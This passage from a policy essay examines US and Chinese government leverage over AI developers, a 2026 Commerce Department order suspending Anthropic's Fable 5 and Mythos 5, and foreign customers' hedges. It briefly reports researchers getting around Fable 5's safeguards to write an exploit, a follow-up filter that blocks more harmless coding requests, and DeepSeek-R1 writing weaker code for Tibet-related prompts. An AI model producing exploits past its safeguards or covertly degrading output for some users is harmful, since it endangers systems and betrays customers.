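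OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating the next day, saying on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to make these decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

A short pause seems reasonable to me if it gives banks and governments time to replace weak encryption before anyone publishes an attack, but the case for it gets weaker every month. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back almost two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates cover models in general, so nobody outside these organizations can say how close China is to the same discoveries. The pause stopped only one line of research, and the companies kept building models.

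The clearance proposal might do more lasting harm, because American developers employ experts from all over the world. Developers would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or keep them out of important research. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. In jhallard's essay, clearance rules are one way a government could push researchers toward the companies it prefers, and interfering with foreign staff's careers might do more damage than seizing chips.

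The NSA apparently got most of what it wanted by asking. In jhallard's story, control over a developer's direction comes last, after a long fight. In this case, the companies seem to have given up that control in one sensitive field within weeks, with some complaints from researchers but no reported resignations. The companies may have agreed with much of the NSA's reasoning. If so, this case is a poor guide to how their staff would react to an order they considered wrong.

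### How China steers its developers

China's government could take over an AI company much more easily than the US government could, but it has mostly chosen not to. It has little need to own these companies because it can influence them in many other ways. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials influence private developers through cybersecurity reviews, rules for registering models, government contracts, partnerships with state-owned companies and access to computing power. State companies build large computing centers that private developers can use.

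The Chinese government also seems to share some of jhallard's worries. In its policy documents, it stresses attracting talent, reforming pay, and letting people move between companies and research institutes. A takeover could drive away the best engineers and make the remaining staff answer to bureaucrats. The company might then fall behind even if the state gave it plenty of computing power.

Chinese developers have done well under this system, which shows that close state involvement doesn't have to ruin a developer. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, estimated that they were about six months behind the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the American frontier models on at least one independent test. Chinese developers have achieved this with far less hardware, since China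 is well behind the US in both chip production and data centers.

It's harder to tell whether steering helped. A developer that is catching up can learn from the leaders' published research, train on their models' answers or benefit from stolen secrets, but none of these would help it much once it led. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another, which Thierer would expect to produce good models. They might have done even better with less supervision, or worse without the state's computing centers.

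China's experience is also weak evidence about the kind of pressure that jhallard describes. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas American developers supply the Pentagon and Anthropic has had engineers inside the NSA. As far as the public record shows, Beijing hasn't forced a leading developer to build something that its best researchers found abhorrent. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might take harder measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, it would probably start with stricter licensing, mandatory government access and more party officials inside the company, and take formal ownership only if those measures failed.

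## Why do foreign customers distrust models that another government can reach?

Foreign customers have more to worry about when a developer is closer to its own government. A hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Ottawa that uses an American model has no vote in American elections, and US law protects its data much less than it protects Americans' data. Foreign customers mainly fear that the developer's government will read their data, cut off their service or alter the model they use. Politicians tend to call these fears "sovereignty", but each depends on different government powers, few of which require the government to hold the weights.

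### Reading customers' data

Most of the worry about data comes from two American laws. One is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 to settle a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Federal agents had obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, and Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland. Under the Act, a company subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. Investigators still need legal process, which for the contents of messages normally means a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause of a crime. The law is therefore a poor tool for mass spying, but it still lets American investigators obtain data that a foreign customer keeps in an American company's data center in Frankfurt.

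Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, should worry a foreign ministry more. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country, and require American companies to help, without a warrant for each person. A special court reviews the agencies' general rules about once a year but doesn't approve individual targets, and the agencies don't have to suspect a target of a crime. The government reported about 268,000 targets for 2023. The European Union's top court cited Section 702 in 2020 when it struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the US.

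In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but that this had never happened.

Prompts to a hosted model are stored on a company's servers, much like emails, so both laws probably cover them. The longer the developer keeps them, the more an agency could collect. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and said the change had "real costs for us with customers". A government can also demand the data that a developer keeps for this purpose.

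A government copy of the weights adds little to this fear, because an agency running its own copy does not learn what a bank in Milan asked the developer's copy. The bank is safe from these laws only if the model runs on machines that no American company controls. Encryption protects it less, because an ordinary server has to decrypt prompts, as it does weights, before using them.

### The order of June 12

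The fear of a cutoff used to be mostly theoretical. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and provided Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to stop every foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

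The department didn't explain its security concern in the letter, but both sides soon gave accounts of it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

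Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including OpenAI's and Moonshot's, so others could check. Tech Policy Press mentions another explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier for critics to see it as part of the Pentagon's quarrel with the company.

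Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Foreign partners in the Mythos program waited longer while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

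Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its models, quick notice of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. The settlement therefore tied the company more closely to the government that had just cut off its foreign customers. Anthropic had apologized to customers for the disruption, but it couldn't promise them there wouldn't be another.

### Is using a model an export?

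Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the letter covered foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence uses in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia.

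The main legal doubt is whether a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a user never sees the weights or the source code, and the department has said that potential access alone isn't a release. The government could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Review's essay answers that the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

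The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it also saw a gap in the law. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export law much better than remote use does, because the weights are the technology itself. Foreign customers would be safest with a copy of the weights on their own machines, but that is what the US government has the clearest power to stop.

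The government could have done all of this, including sending the letter, without holding the weights or seeing any of Anthropic's code.

### How foreign governments and companies responded

The G7 leaders met in France three days later. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed Washington's recognition of the dangers of frontier models. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if the government switched access on and off, and promised more money for French AI as insurance, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). A former French prime minister compared AI to electricity that somebody else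 can unplug.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). So the allies' immediate request was for more access to American AI. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that before the order, selected organizations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their systems, and that the European Union wanted access as well.

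Some of the alarm was overstated. A British member of parliament said hospitals had suddenly lost Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few can have relied on it. IAPP also published a more sympathetic reading, in which officials used the only legal tool they had and cut off Europe unintentionally. That seems plausible, since Americans lost the models too, but it would hardly reassure a foreign customer, because an accidental cutoff lasts as long as a deliberate one.

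Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software company Corridor, told The Verge that American companies had also reacted and were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Altering the model

A government that can influence a developer can change what foreign customers get from a hosted model. The June dispute led to a mild example, in which Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter for Fable 5. The filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, for users everywhere. Anthropic disclosed this, and most customers would probably accept it as a security fix. They worry more about unannounced changes, such as a model giving slanted answers about a trade dispute or writing insecure code for a foreign ministry.

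Here too, a government copy has little direct effect, because changing it doesn't alter the copy customers use. But an agency could use the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave, then try them on a foreign organization that uses the same model. This is the only fear that a government copy makes somewhat more reasonable.

Running a downloaded model locally protects a customer from later changes to it, but not from anything the developer trained into it beforehand. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious flaws in about 19% of ordinary tests, and in about 27% of tests where the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had planned this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow China's political rules. A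 buyer would also have trouble telling a side effect from sabotage.

### Restrictions on Chinese services

Several governments have treated DeepSeek much as some Europeans now want to treat American companies. A 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek stores its app's data in China. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices within days. South Korea suspended new downloads in February, found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and allowed downloads again in April after the company made changes. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German app stores.

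Most of these measures covered an app or government devices, so people could still download the weights and run them elsewhere. Microsoft likewise banned its staff from using DeepSeek's app but offered the R1 model to customers on its own cloud. CAISI, the US testing center, reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen almost 1,000% since January. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national program builds on it. Chinese companies have lost some users of their services because of distrust of Beijing, but their models have continued to spread.

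### Forecasts after the Snowden disclosures

The effect of distrust on American sales has a longer record in cloud computing. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the program through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies under Section 702. That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10% to 20% of their foreign business to foreign rivals. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the whole industry's losses could reach $180 billion.

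Some American companies did lose business. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with the phone company Verizon in 2014. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances, though price and technology sharing also counted against the company.

Amazon's cloud sales grew from $3.1 billion in 2013, the year of the Snowden disclosures, to $12.2 billion in 2016. They might have grown faster without the disclosures, so this doesn't prove that distrust had no effect on sales. European companies' share of their home cloud market is better evidence. It fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, and then stopped falling. If European providers won many customers because of the disclosures, they didn't keep them for long.

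Microsoft also tested whether customers would pay for protection from US government access. In 2016 it opened a German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the data, so Microsoft couldn't hand it over on its own. The service cost more and lacked some features. Although many people had said they wanted a cloud the NSA couldn't reach, too few bought this one, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers two years later and eventually closed it.

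### What Europe has bought since 2025

The recent European moves look more serious, partly because they began before the Anthropic order. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but the court then decided to replace its Microsoft office software. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine. France has announced it will replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, citing Anthropic's case.

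Most of these decisions concern email, office software and search, for which good substitutes exist. The largest plans for AI are still mostly intentions. On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centers, cloud services and AI. The Commission hasn't settled who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and any supplier could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the plan "very feeble".

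Even the money governments spend on sovereignty often goes to American companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two University of Surrey researchers, cites an index of national AI projects by CNAS, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it uses American chips and had to accept US limits on its cooperation with China.

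AI developers don't publish enough about their foreign customers for outsiders to measure how much business they lost because of the June order. CEPA, another Washington think tank, published an opinion piece saying that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere, but it is much easier for customers to express interest in alternatives than to switch to them.

### What each hedge gives up

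Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries prepare for a cutoff without trying to match American frontier models. The costs in this table are their rough estimates, and the last two columns apply their argument to the three fears.

| Hedge | Cost | What it protects | What the customer gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run open-weight models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Data, continuity and freedom from later changes | Some months of progress, and more on difficult hacking tasks |
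| Fine-tune a national model from open weights | Under $10 million per model | The same, plus better service in local languages | Frontier ability on most general work |
| Train a frontier model at home | Over $1 billion for one training run by 2027, plus data centers and staff | Nearly everything except the supply of chips | Money for other defenses, probably without catching up |
| Negotiate guarantees with the US | Mainly diplomatic | Continuity, if Washington keeps its word | No capability, but some freedom in foreign policy |

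Open-weight models are the most useful hedge, and they are getting better. In August the UK's AI Security Institute put the best ones four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In a joint British and American test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

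The gap may be smaller for an ordinary customer, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which customers can't do, and Fable 5 now refuses more legitimate security work than it did at launch. But downloading open weights doesn't protect a country that has nowhere to run them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for running Kimi K3.

A customer that switches entirely to an open-weight model uses a weaker tool all year, while one that uses the best American model and keeps a tested fallback uses the weaker tool only during a cutoff, which in 2026 would have been 19 days, or about 5% of the year. If continuity is the only concern, the fallback is clearly better, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend roughly that, with two suppliers in different countries and an open-weight model stored locally. But this arrangement leaves data within American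 reach on the other 346 days, so a ministry with secrets should always use the local model for its sensitive work.

Hosting a closed American model on a customer's own isolated machines, as some suppliers already do with their models, protects the customer's data and prevents a remote shutdown. But the US could still block delivery of the next version, and export law applies more easily to weights than to remote use. In 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use in an emergency. An AI developer could do the same with encrypted weights, but it would need to put them there before a dispute began, and American officials might well object to another copy of a frontier model abroad.

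### China may close the door on open weights

Hedging with open-weight models depends heavily on China, whose developers publish most of the strongest ones. On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access over the internet. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the strongest models are the main target.

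*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open-weight models. Reuters had already reported in the summer that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a system in which developers freely release basic models, frontier models go through a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

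If the final rules stop developers from publishing their best weights but let them sell hosted access, foreign customers will lose the protection of running those models themselves and be left with hosted access that exposes their data and can stop working at any time. Beijing can't recall weights already downloaded, so a stored copy would still work as a fallback, but it would fall further behind newer models every month. Woodward and Rogoyski say the US has also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Such restrictions could make it harder for allies to get the models through American platforms.

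A more skeptical argument in Lawfare compares these models to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to Ethiopia. The weights are nearly free, but running them well may lead a country to use Chinese chips, cloud services and technical support. That seems a bigger risk for a poor country that buys the whole package than for one that runs the weights on machines it already has.

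### Customers with few alternatives

The strongest counterargument is that distrustful customers will complain but keep buying. According to CNAS, the 50 top-ranked models all come from the US or China, and the two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is well behind. A bank that gives up the best model may be worse at finding flaws in its own software, while the criminals attacking it use whichever model they like.

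Satellite navigation suggests that distrustful customers may add an alternative without giving up the original. The US military controls GPS and could deny it to others, so Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski use this to show that even close allies don't fully trust assurances about access. But Europeans kept using GPS alongside Galileo, as most phones do, and the GPS signal is free, so the US lost very little. AI developers depend on revenue from customers, so they would lose more if foreign customers added a second supplier, though probably far less than if those customers left altogether.

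Some allies may even prefer a supplier with close ties to the US government. In 2024 Australia agreed to spend at least A$2 billion on a top-secret cloud from Amazon, which already served the CIA. A government that shares intelligence with Washington has already accepted much of the risk that Washington will see its data. It may care more about whether China can steal the model, and a developer that gets warnings from the NSA should be harder to steal from. This reasoning makes sense for the defense ministries of close allies, but much less for an Indian manufacturer or a Brazilian court, which gains little from the NSA's protection and may be one of its targets.

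### Does lost revenue make the home country less safe?

Foreign customers help pay for the research and computing power that keep American models ahead. Suppose a developer earns 40% of its revenue abroad and loses a fifth of that, the upper end of what the 2013 forecasters assumed. Its total revenue falls by 8%. If its progress slowed in proportion, a seven-month lead over rivals would take 7 / 0.08 months, or about seven years, to disappear. Losing every foreign customer would cut revenue by 40%, and the same lead would disappear in about a year and a half. Progress doesn't follow revenue exactly, and investors can cover a gap for a while. Still, a loss of the size people feared after Snowden would probably do little harm to the country's security by itself, while losing most foreign customers would do a lot.

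The harm could be greater if the money goes to Chinese developers, who would have more to spend on catching up. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of a cutoff may choose Chinese AI. American companies would then see less of how people misuse models, and Washington would have less influence over the rules. Wharton researcher Jonathan Iwry told Fortune that unilateral control might give the US more leverage in the short term but push allies to depend less on the country in the long term. The leverage also shrinks each time Washington uses it, because customers prepare for the next cutoff.

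A cutoff can also hurt American security more directly. Defenders in allied countries were using Mythos to find flaws in power, water and communications systems, and some of those countries presumably host American troops or supply American companies. During the cutoff, those defenders had to wait for access while hackers still had their own tools. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model, possibly including people the company needed to fix the problem.

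Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the US publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, and keep access open for their cyber defenders even when it cuts off everyone else. The US would give up little by doing this, since it could still act quickly against a real threat. These steps would reassure foreign customers about a cutoff more than a promise never to hold the weights would, though they would do nothing about Section 702.
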